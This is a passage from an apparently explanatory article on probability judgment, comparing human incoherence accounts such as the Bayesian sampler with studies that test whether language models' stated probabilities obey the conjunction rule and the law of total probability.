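Sundh and colleagues instead applied their test, which relates variance to mean, to each person's three answers to a question. A negative intercept in this test points to a prior. They reanalysed both weather experiments and ran two more, one about the weather and one about future events such as an early British general election.

| Questions | People | Estimated mental samples per answer | Estimated prior (β) | People with a significant intercept of their own |
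|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy/frosty and normal/typical | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 21 |
| Cold/rainy, windy/cloudy and warm/snowy | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 4 |
| New weather questions | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 27 |
| Future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 24 |

The overall intercept was negative in all four experiments. The variance was largest for answers near 50%, whereas an account that adds the same random error to every answer predicts equal variance for all answers. The estimated priors are close to 0.27, the value Zhu and colleagues had derived from everyday probability words, even though the two estimates come from unrelated data.

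The estimated sample sizes are much smaller than those from the earlier fits to individual answers, which had medians of 10 and 48. Sundh and colleagues trust the smaller figures more. When they tested both methods on simulated people whose sample sizes they knew, the earlier method overestimated the number of samples by about 20 on average, and the new method by less than one.

Only 76 of the 323 people had a significant intercept individually. Three answers per question are usually too few to detect a small intercept in one person, so this is only weak evidence against a prior. Rounding is a bigger worry, because someone who answers "5%" every time to a question about rare weather has a mean above zero and no scatter, which lowers the intercept even if the person uses no prior. Powell found that about nine in ten answers in the first two experiments were multiples of five.

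Powell reanalysed those two experiments, allowing for rounding and stray answers, and reached a different conclusion. The account that best fitted the average answers treated "if" questions as the Bayesian sampler does, with people calling to mind only days that meet the condition. But misreading fitted individual answers better than a prior did. Under the Bayesian sampler, no answer should fall below *d*, the amount that the prior adds, or above 1−*d*. By Powell's best estimates of *d*, 41% of the answers in one experiment and 60% in the other fell outside these limits. The Bayesian sampler could fit the data only by treating between 26% and 43% of answers as stray, compared with 11% and 4% for an account based on misreading.

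The two analyses disagree partly because they estimate *d* from different features of the data. Sundh and colleagues infer it from scatter. Powell infers it from averages, by calculating how much pull toward 0.5 would turn coherent probabilities into the answers people gave. For the experiment with the less closely related pairs, Sundh and colleagues get about 0.05, while Powell's estimate is above one third for 37 of 83 people.

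Both estimates could be right if people misread cases and also apply a prior, since misreading pulls answers toward 0.5 without affecting the intercept. But if the prior contributes only 0.05, a total pull of one third would require people to misread nearly one case in three, whereas simulations of probability theory plus noise have often assumed about one in ten. Part of the apparent pull toward 0.5 may be some other kind of incoherence, which Powell's analysis would count as pull because it assumes coherent underlying probabilities.

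### High and low rates of the conjunction fallacy

How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how likely the events are. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites experiments by Fisk and Pidgeon in which up to 85% of people committed it when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but as few as 10% did when both were unlikely.

The low rates are a problem for averaging accounts, in which people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of the probabilities of A and B. This average always exceeds the lower of the two probabilities, unless they are equal. Random error can therefore reduce the fallacy rate to 50% but no further. Costello and Watts added extra misreading for compound events to explain the high rates.

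Other experiments count against the idea that people judge probability by resemblance. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, about whom people had no stereotypes. When the parts were equally probable, people committed the conjunction fallacy as often as they did in problems like Linda's. They also committed it as often when the parts concerned different people, for example that Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz. These results fit the sampling accounts, but also averaging.

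Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, object that recent experiments contradict Costello and Watts's noise explanation of the conjunction fallacy. They add that even if noise did cause the fallacy, people's judgments would still be systematically biased, so Costello and Watts need to explain in what sense people are "surprisingly rational".

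Tentori and others have a rival explanation, which is that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports a claim and not just to how probable the claim is. In an invented example, a woman with a music degree is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but her degree supports only the claim that she gives lessons. People might agree that, if she is a mountaineer, she is more likely to own an umbrella than to give lessons, yet still judge "mountaineer who gives music lessons" more probable than "mountaineer who owns an umbrella".

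Zhu and colleagues report that average judgments sometimes reverse in this way, and concede that the Bayesian sampler cannot explain it. Its prior pulls all answers toward 0.5 without changing their order. The probability theory plus noise model can produce the reversal with suitable settings. The rival explanation also has a problem, because the fallacy is less common, not more, when the evidential support is stronger.

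Nilsson, Juslin and Winman objected in 2016 that the sums Costello and Watts use as evidence for probability theory would also match its predictions if people averaged. Suppose someone gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.10 and "feminist" a probability of 0.80. For "and" they take a weighted average with a weight of 0.7 on the less likely part, and for "or" they put the 0.7 on the more likely part. Their answers are 0.31 and 0.59, which add up to 0.90, as do 0.10 and 0.80. The sum in the four-term identity is therefore exactly zero, even though 0.31 for "feminist bank teller" breaks the conjunction rule. Costello and Watts accept that averaging makes this prediction. Their argument from low fallacy rates still counts against averaging, but the sum alone is not enough to show that coherent probabilities underlie people's answers.

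Some researchers suspect that people are answering a different question from the one they were asked. For instance, they may judge how well Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller instead of how likely she is to be one. Or they may trust a source more after it tells them something plausible, such as that Linda is a feminist. Zhu and colleagues report that later experiments counted against both suggestions.

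The order of questions also affects people's answers. Sundh and colleagues note that the share of people who say Clinton is honest depends on whether they have already answered the same question about Gore. Order should make no difference if people draw independent samples for each question. An account based on quantum probability predicts such effects, while defenders of probability theory plus noise can explain them by supposing that one question makes certain cases easier to recall for the next. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher compared these two accounts in four experiments, and probability theory plus noise better matched the probability identities computed from people's judgments.

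### Inconsistent beliefs at the same time

A person who answers 70% now and 80% later may have sampled different cases or changed their mind, so the two answers don't show that they held inconsistent beliefs at any one time. Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) looked for people who hold inconsistent beliefs simultaneously. It treated guesses about matters such as the world's airports as unsuitable for this purpose, because people may have no real beliefs about such matters.

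In their first experiment, they asked 500 people three linked factual questions in quick succession. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. People could answer "I don't know", which discouraged guessing. About 20% gave inconsistent answers in this order, but only 8% did so in the reverse order, in which the first two questions brought the relevant facts to mind before people had to say whether whales have hair.

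A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether those who gave inconsistent answers had merely changed how they understood a question. Some questions invited such a change. For example, people may agree that all ducks lay eggs, thinking of the species, and then deny that male ducks do. On questions like the whale ones, 42% of people with inconsistent answers blamed the answers themselves, compared with 8% on questions like the duck ones. Sommer and Lombrozo cautiously estimate that 8% of participants were genuinely inconsistent, counting only those who gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and blamed the answers themselves.

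The effect of question order supports the general idea that people's judgments depend on what they have called to mind. It doesn't show that their credences are incoherent, because people gave outright answers rather than credences. Someone could be 70% sure that whales are mammals, 70% sure that all mammals have hair, and 40% sure that whales have hair. These credences are coherent, but if the person gives the answer they think more likely to each question, they will say that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair, and that whales don't have hair.

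### What a good fit shows about underlying probabilities

The accounts fitted by Zhu and colleagues and by Powell all assume coherent underlying probabilities. For each person and each pair of weather words, three free probabilities determine the underlying probabilities for all 20 questions. Comparing the Bayesian sampler with probability theory plus noise therefore tests how people turn cases into answers, but it cannot test coherence because both accounts assume it.

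The accounts could still have fitted badly, because they have to match 20 average answers using only three probabilities and a few other settings. In Powell's analysis, the best account's predictions correlated with the average answers to each question at 0.96 in one experiment and 0.88 in the other. For individual people's averages, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.69. Coherent probabilities pulled toward 0.5 therefore summarise the averages well, especially the group averages. But an account without coherent probabilities might fit as well, and neither analysis included one. Zhu and colleagues explain that many rival accounts do not predict answers to every kind of question in the experiments.

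Some of the best evidence that people judge by recalling cases also raises a further difficulty. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues recount, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, probably because "ing" is a better cue for recalling words. If so, θ itself depends on the cue, and two wordings can have underlying probabilities that contradict each other. Neither averaging nor correcting for the prior would remove that contradiction.

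## The 2024 comparison of language models with the Bayesian sampler

In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu, who had helped develop the Bayesian sampler, and Thomas Griffiths gave language models the tests that psychologists had given people. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* they reported that the models' answers broke the rules of probability in a human-like way, and suggested that something like the Bayesian sampler produced them. If so, language models could have coherent underlying probabilities even though the probabilities they report are incoherent. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as the basis for that suggestion.

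### Identities and repeated answers

Zhu and Griffiths tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy", and half were about developments by 2025, such as cities banning fossil-fuel vehicles and a third of new cars being electric. For each pair they asked for the probability of A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "A or B", for 144 questions in all. They told the models to give their "subjective evaluation" and to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

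The researchers tested each model at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable next token, and at a temperature of 1, where they asked every question five times.

They then combined the answers into eight probability identities. The Bayesian sampler predicts that each identity's average will be *d* multiplied by its surplus of positive terms over negative ones, where *d* is the constant that the sampler's prior adds to the mean report. The table compares the sampler with two models that each give one fixed answer to every question, using the value of *d* from the running example, with ten cases and a β of 1.

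| Positive terms minus negative terms | Number of identities | Bayesian sampler (*d* = 0.083) | Always answers 0.5 | Always answers 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |

All four language models showed the human pattern, with larger deviations for identities with more surplus positive terms. The variance of the models' repeated answers also formed an inverted U when plotted against their mean, as it does for people.

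In both families, the larger model deviated less from zero, though neither was fully coherent. Its variance curve was also lower and wider. Under the Bayesian sampler, a larger number of cases would explain all of this. With β at 1, increasing the number of cases from ten to thirty reduces *d* from 0.083 to 0.031 and the highest variance from 0.017 to 0.007. But the four models differed in training data and computing power as well as in size, and two models per family are too few to separate these influences.

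Zhu and Griffiths took the agreement among the four models as a strong sign that the pattern is inherent in autoregressive models, which generate text by predicting one token after another. In their theoretical argument, they try to explain why it would be.

### From next-token prediction to a hidden probability

The argument uses de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on their order. Someone who treats coin tosses as exchangeable considers heads-heads-tails as likely as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti showed that, if the sequence could go on forever, this person's predictions must match those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance θ of heads and updates a prior over θ by Bayes' rule. If the prior is Beta(β, β) and *S* of the first *N* tosses were heads, the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is (*S*+β)/(*N*+2β).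 A Bayesian sampler's report follows the same formula, so a system that only predicts the next toss well can act as if it were estimating a hidden probability.

To apply this to a language model, Zhu and Griffiths write $w_{1:n}$ for the words of the question and $w_{n+1}$ for the number the model gives in reply. The derivation has three steps.

1. Assume that the words are exchangeable. The model's distribution over answers then becomes an average over θ, the underlying probability of the event in the question:

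$$p(w_{n+1}\mid w_{1:n})=\int p(w_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid w_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

2. Assume truthful reporting, so that if the underlying probability is θ, the answer is θ. The most probable answer is then the most probable value of θ, which is the mode of the posterior $p(\theta\mid w_{1:n})$.

3. Assume that the mode is close to the mean. The answer is then approximately

$$\int\theta\,p(\theta\mid w_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

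A Bayesian sampler also produces a posterior mean, but it conditions on mental samples, whereas this formula conditions on the words of the question. Because of this parallel, Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the two may be linked.

The first assumption, exchangeability, is false if taken literally, since "Will Greece leave before Britain?" and "Will Britain leave before Greece?" contain the same words but are different questions. Zhu and Griffiths concede that exchangeability may not hold strictly for tokens, and treat it as a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

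Language models seem to violate exchangeability even where it would be most natural. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses and gives heads a 70% chance. If it generates the next toss itself, drawing heads 70% of the time, and then predicts the one after, exchangeability requires its predictions to still average 70%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this requirement and concluded that models do not learn from examples in a prompt by Bayesian inference. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the predictions of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted, especially on longer sequences. The 2024 comparison included two of those three model families.

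Truthful reporting assumes that there is a θ and that the answer reveals it, and much of the dispute about credences is over these two claims. Griffiths and Zhu themselves later loosened the assumption of truthful reporting in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), which suggests that a model's stated probabilities may differ from those it represents internally.

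The third assumption matters. Suppose one of ten cases is a hit and β is 1. The posterior mean is 2/12, or 0.167, while the mode is 0.10. When β is 1, the mode always equals the share of hits, so a system that reported the mode would be coherent on average. The incoherence that the derivation is supposed to explain appears only when the mean replaces the mode. With a much stronger prior the two are closer (when β is 5, the mean is 0.30 and the mode is 0.28), but the estimates of β for people are around 0.3.

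Even with all three assumptions, nothing in the derivation corresponds to the sampling. A Bayesian sampler's reports vary because it draws a different sample of cases each time, but in the derivation, repeating a question in the same words gives the same posterior mean. The derivation also doesn't specify the prior. A Bayesian sampler is incoherent because it uses the same generic prior for simple and compound questions, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't imply that a language model does this.

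### What the inverted U rules out

As the table shows, a model that always answered 0.5 would produce the human pattern across the identities, and one that always answered 0.083 would match the sampler exactly. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge the first possibility, but point out that people rarely give one fixed answer, and that the answers of both people and language models vary when they are asked again.

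The variation rules out some trivial explanations. A model that always gives the same answer would have no variance. A model that gives a coherent answer five times in six and otherwise answers 0.5 would have the same averages as the sampler in the table for every question. But its variance would be zero for events with a probability of 0.5 and greatest for those near 0 or 1, which is the opposite of an inverted U.

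Many other processes would pass this test, because a bounded scale tends to produce an inverted U. Answers between 0 and 1 with mean *M* cannot have a variance above *M*(1−*M*), so the maximum is 0.25 when the mean is 0.5 and about 0.02 when the mean is 0.02. Random error on a log-odds scale also produces an inverted U without any mental samples. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the exact shape of the curve, but five repeats give only a rough estimate of each question's variance. If the answers were normally distributed, the standard error of that estimate would be about 70% of the variance.

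The results at a temperature of 0 are more of a problem for the sampling interpretation. An early version of *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that incoherence was only slightly greater at the higher temperature. At a temperature of 0 the model does not choose tokens at random, so random token choice cannot be the main source of the incoherence.

For a Bayesian sampler, though, bias and variation go together. If its answers to uncertain questions never vary, it must be using either so many cases that the prior has almost no effect, or no cases, which makes every answer 0.5. A model that gives graded, incoherent and perfectly steady answers fits neither description.

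The study does not show that the network draws samples of events. Given the same text, a network computes the same scores, apart from small numerical differences between runs, and the random step comes afterwards, when the program picks a token. The models also had to reply with a bare number, so they could not write out cases first. The network may compute in one pass roughly what a sampler would report on average, but *N* would then describe how strongly answers lean towards 0.5 rather than the number of samples drawn.

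The data also do not distinguish the Bayesian sampler from probability theory plus noise, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge. The study did not ask about conditional probabilities, which might have distinguished the two, and rounded answers can distort the variance curve in language models as they do in people. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler because other researchers had already described next-token prediction as implicit Bayesian inference, so their preference depends more on the derivation than on the models' answers.

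### Learning the pattern from people

A simpler explanation is that the models learned to answer as people do. Their training text contains many human judgments about what is likely, and a network that predicts such text well may pick up people's biases along with their knowledge. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave three OpenAI models 61 reasoning problems for which a theory of human thinking predicts particular answers, some correct and some fallacious. GPT-3 gave the predicted answer to 59% of the problems, GPT-3.5 to 77% and GPT-4 to 75%. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggested that more advanced models may make more human-like mistakes, because human writing contains the relevant patterns of thought.

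Imitation could also produce the inverted U. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people judge how likely each of 210 conclusions was, such as that crops perished after a drought. People agreed most about very likely and very unlikely conclusions, and they never closely agreed that a conclusion was of medium likelihood. A model that had learned the spread of numbers people give would show the same curve. Its five answers would then be more like answers from five different people than repeated answers from one person.

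Language models also produce some numbers more often than others for reasons largely unrelated to the event being judged. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to choose a number at random favour ones such as 7 and 42, probably because these are common in training text. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B was much better at recognising which biased coin had produced a set of results than at simulating the coin, and its simulated results contained too many ones. The spread of a model's outputs is therefore a poor guide to any distribution inside it.

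The imitation explanation also has difficulties. Few people have written down how probable it is that a day in England will be hazy and not warm, so a model would need to have learned a general habit of judgment, not just particular answers. Imitation explains less clearly why the larger models in the 2024 study were more coherent, although they may have learned more from text that handles probability correctly.

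### Evidence from newer models

Later studies confirm that stated probabilities are often incoherent, but offer little support for the Bayesian sampler in particular. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used several methods to measure language models' confidence in claims whose truth is unsettled, and found incoherence in the models of the time.

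Zhu, Yan and Griffiths asked Google's Gemma-2-9b for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events and of their complements. The sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. The researchers present this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the Bayesian sampler predicts that the sums will average exactly 1. Random variation alone could produce the 0.13 average, because the measure ignores whether each sum was above or below 1.

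They also tried to extract better probabilities from the network's internal state. They trained a second network to compress that state into ten numbers, so that reversing the sign of one number gave the state for the opposite event. Reading this number as log-odds reduced the average incoherence on new dice questions from 0.14 to 0.04, with about the same accuracy. But the method imposes the complement rule during training, and dividing each pair of stated answers by their total made those answers just as coherent. The result shows that the internal state contains information about the probabilities, but not that a coherent θ produces the model's answers.

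Other findings fit the account less well. *Latent Coherence* reports that when newer models' direct answers lean away from the totals implied by their other answers, they lean in different directions. This counts against a tendency inherent in all autoregressive models. Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to judge each of the study's 210 conclusions 30 times. The models avoided the middle of the scale, where the Bayesian sampler's prior should push them, and their answers varied far less than different people's answers. The smaller variation also counts against the idea that the models simply imitate people. For 30 of the conclusions, the researchers compared low and high reasoning settings. If more reasoning meant more samples, the typical answer should have moved away from 0.5 at the high setting, but no model's median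 changed significantly on any of the 30.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) come closest to a rebuttal in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They gave GPT-5 questions about whether Biden or Trump would win various states, which 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election. For each respondent, they told the model to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

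| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss when two opposite outcomes should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss when four exclusive combinations should sum to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judgments that exceed A or B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judgments that fall below A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

A Bayesian sampler's estimates for the four combinations would sum to 1 + 2*d* on average, so *d* for GPT-5 could be at most about 0.0005. A pull that small cannot explain why nearly a fifth of its conjunction judgments were wrong. Enough random scatter could explain the errors, but it would also have made the sums stray from 1. Imannezhad and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-5's errors do not come from noise, and see a closer resemblance to an early quantum account of judgment.

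The paper's other main evidence is that GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction errors were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), while people's were uncorrelated. A more ordinary explanation is that the model works out the probability of "A or B" by adding those of A and B and subtracting that of "A and B". Then whenever its probability for "A and B" exceeds that for A, its probability for "A or B" falls short of that for B by the same amount.

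GPT-5's near-perfect sums may be partly due to the set-up, because it had access to its seven most recent answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found newer models far more coherent within a single conversation than across separate ones. They also describe the 2024 comparison as limited to "two-event toy settings". Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other lengths of memory, so their results are not a direct repeat of the 2024 comparison.

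### Telling a sampling mechanism from imitation

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues that agreement between human and model choices does not by itself identify a shared mechanism. Testing more identities of the same kind would therefore not help much. A stricter test would use the fact that a Bayesian sampler's bias and scatter depend on the same quantities. The identities with one surplus positive term give an estimate of *d*. The variance curve gives another, because its intercept divided by its slope equals −*d*(1−*d*). The two estimates should agree, even when a change in the model or the task alters the number of samples.

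Researchers could test whether language models copy incoherent probability judgments from their training text. They might train one small network on text in which all the stated probabilities are coherent, and an otherwise identical one on text with human-like errors. If only the second gave incoherent answers to new questions, the errors would have come from the text. If both did, that would support Zhu and Griffiths's claim that next-token prediction itself causes the errors, but it would not show that either network samples.

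To get evidence of sampling, researchers would need to find the samples and change them. They could look in the reasoning of newer models, which often write out cases before they answer. Kamath and colleagues read 100 examples of this reasoning and found alternative outcomes in 90 of them. For example, one model considered that someone with a flat bicycle tyre might replace it or take it to a shop instead of pumping it up. An experimenter could add or delete cases like these and check whether the final number changes as (*S*+β)/(*N*+2β) predicts. For models that answer at once, an experimenter could instead edit the network's internal state, which Zhu, Yan and Griffiths name as a next step for their method.

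## Linked questions: conjunction errors and probability rules in newer models

The Linda problem is now a poor test of language models because it and its solution appear many times in their training data. To test whether a model's judgments obey the rules of probability, researchers now disguise famous puzzles or link questions in ways textbooks don't cover. Newer models still answer many of these questions incoherently. How often they do so depends heavily on whether the question supplies numbers to calculate with and whether the model has access to its earlier answers.

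### Linda under other names

Research reviewed by Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed the conjunction fallacy and sometimes did worse than people, while GPT-4 made fewer such errors. Some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the puzzle. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) proposed showing a model a solved example before the question, once with Linda and once with the character renamed Bob. The name doesn't affect the logic, so doing worse with Bob would suggest that the model associates "Linda" with the right answer instead of reasoning.

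Another approach is to change the puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The description already gives the answer, yet the paper presents the reply of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium", in which the original puzzle distorts the answer. Neither option is a conjunction, so a wrong answer is not a conjunction fallacy. It suggests that the model is recalling the original puzzle, in which case its success on that puzzle is weak evidence of coherence.

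Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 exercises where intuition is likely to mislead. Accuracy was on average more than 20% lower on disguised versions of famous paradoxes than on the originals. Some stronger models recognised the paradoxes despite the disguise, so this difference may understate how much the models rely on memory.

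One disguised version reverses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three. Here the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the other one. A contestant who first picked the right sheep would always see this, while one who first picked the car would see it only half the time. Staying therefore wins two times in three, but several models still advised switching. A model could make this calculation error and still give coherent probabilities.

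In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested the conjunction rule on Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. They asked Jev the original question 500 times, and it chose correctly every time. But when they changed the person, occupation and activist group, Jev chose the conjunction all 500 times, giving the correct answer a probability of less than 3%.

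They then wrote 30 more scenarios and put each one to Jev 500 times. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of the 15,000 responses, close to the 52% in the running example of a Bayesian sampler that draws fewer cases for compound questions. But the errors followed a different pattern. The sampler draws fresh cases each time, so it errs on some occasions and not on others. Jev was wrong every time on nine scenarios and right every time on eleven, so most of the variation lay between scenarios. The order of the options also mattered, and in two scenarios reversing it moved accuracy from 0% to 100%.

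Small changes of wording also affect inferences about what is probable. Two independent events can each have a 70% chance of happening while the chance of both is only 49%, so "probably A" and "probably B" do not imply "probably A and B". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested whether 29 models would reject this inference. On average, they rejected it 12.8 percentage points more often when it concerned two people doing one activity than when it concerned one person doing two. The accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet was 96.5% with two people and 56.5% with one.

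A model may also commit the conjunction fallacy because a prompt asks it to answer as a person would. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models stood in for human participants. Like the people, all six rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable on average than "bank teller", and four showed a wider gap than the people did. The people's average ratings were 3.38 and 2.43, while Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged 4.26 and 2.00. These ratings show how the models portray human judgment, which may differ from how they judge when they aren't asked to imitate people.

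### Direct answers and hidden states

In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested a rule that no famous puzzle covers. In one item, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the information provided. Its probability that the plant will close should then agree with its answers about the gazette. The rule that connects them, known as the law of total probability, weights the chance of closure in each case by how probable that case is:

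$$P(X)=P(z)\,P(X\mid z)+P(\text{not }z)\,P(X\mid\text{not }z)$$

Here *X* is the closure and *z* is the hidden state in which the gazette is careful. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

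Potash put each question to the model in a separate call, so that no answer could influence another. He compared the direct answer for *X* with the decomposition, the sum calculated from the model's other answers. The residual is the direct answer minus the decomposition, measured in log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual could come from real inconsistency or from answers that happen to vary. To separate the two, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). If $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for case *i* and $\sigma^2$ is the typical variance between wordings, the persistent part is

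$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The subtraction is needed because an average of three answers still contains a third of their variance. For example, residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, so the persistent part is the square root of 0.09 − 0.04/3, or about 0.28. Residuals of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 average to zero, so the subtraction gives a negative number, which is counted as zero. Potash pooled 83 cases in this way.

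| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Average lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
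| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

An asterisk marks a persistent part whose 95% interval excludes zero. The persistent part can exceed the average residual because it weights large residuals more heavily and uses only some of the items.

The two most coherent models departed from the probability rules by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have equal average residuals, but GLM's mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging repeats would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's stay away from zero, so averaging would help it less. The evidence is limited because the intervals are wide and the three wordings are very similar. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes any variation that would have occurred if the same wording had been repeated.

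Persistent incoherence was mostly specific to particular items. For every model, the average residual, which also includes noise, was largest when *X* was a conjunction of several claims and the evidence was verbal (for example, sources described as "almost always correct"). On these items it was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. On conjunctions, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its decompositions, as they would be if it overestimated conjunctions relative to their parts. Gemini's tended to be lower, so a single tendency to overrate conjunctions cannot explain both results.

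In every model, larger residuals were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. A large residual is therefore a sign of error, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the residual was above 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

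Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not have larger or smaller residuals, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. This result, like the unchanged medians that Kamath and colleagues found, counts against the idea that extra reasoning means extra mental samples.

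### What a Bayesian sampler would do with hidden states

The formulas for the Bayesian sampler predict a particular pattern of residuals, which Potash did not test. Suppose the hidden variable has two states, and that every report rests on the same number of mental samples, *N*. The mean report for an underlying probability θ is then

$$s\theta+\frac{1-s}{2},\qquad s=\frac{N}{N+2\beta}$$

Here *s* is the weight on the samples. Write *p* for the probability of *z*, and *a* and *b* for the probabilities of *X* if *z* is true and if it is false. Separate calls use separate samples, so the average of each product in the decomposition is the product of the averages:

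$$\left(sp+\tfrac{1-s}{2}\right)\left(sa+\tfrac{1-s}{2}\right)+\left(s(1-p)+\tfrac{1-s}{2}\right)\left(sb+\tfrac{1-s}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying this out and subtracting it from the mean direct answer gives

$$s(1-s)\left[P(X)-\frac{a+b}{2}\right]$$

The direct answer therefore exceeds the decomposition when *X* is more probable than the plain average of the two conditionals. With ten samples and β at 1, *s* is 10/12. If *p* is 0.8 and the conditionals are 0.9 and 0.3, the underlying probability of *X* is 0.78, and the mean direct answer is 0.733. The mean reports are 0.75 for *p*, 0.25 for 1 − *p*, and 0.833 and 0.333 for the conditionals. These combine to 0.708, so the gap is 0.025. On the log-odds scale, this gap between the averages is about 0.12, as large as the average residual for Opus.

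This is the identity from the ice and frost example with its sign reversed, so the original probability theory plus noise model predicts an average of zero. The term in brackets also equals (*p* − ½)(*a* − *b*). The gap disappears when the two hidden states are equally likely, and changes sign when the less likely state favours *X*. A Bayesian sampler would therefore show persistent incoherence that varied from item to item, much as the language models did, so the absence of a large shared bias does not count against the Bayesian sampler account.

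Haiku and Gemini lean in opposite directions, which is harder to explain with the sampler. Both models answered the same items, so their residuals should have had the same sign unless they judged the hidden states quite differently. Drawing fewer samples for conjunctions would raise the direct answer to an improbable conjunction, which might account for Haiku but not for Gemini. A better test would plot each model's residuals, in probabilities instead of log-odds, against (*p* − ½)(*a* − *b*). The sampler predicts a straight line with a slope of *s*(1−*s*) and an average gap of at most 0.125 for any item.

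### Separate chats and a single chat

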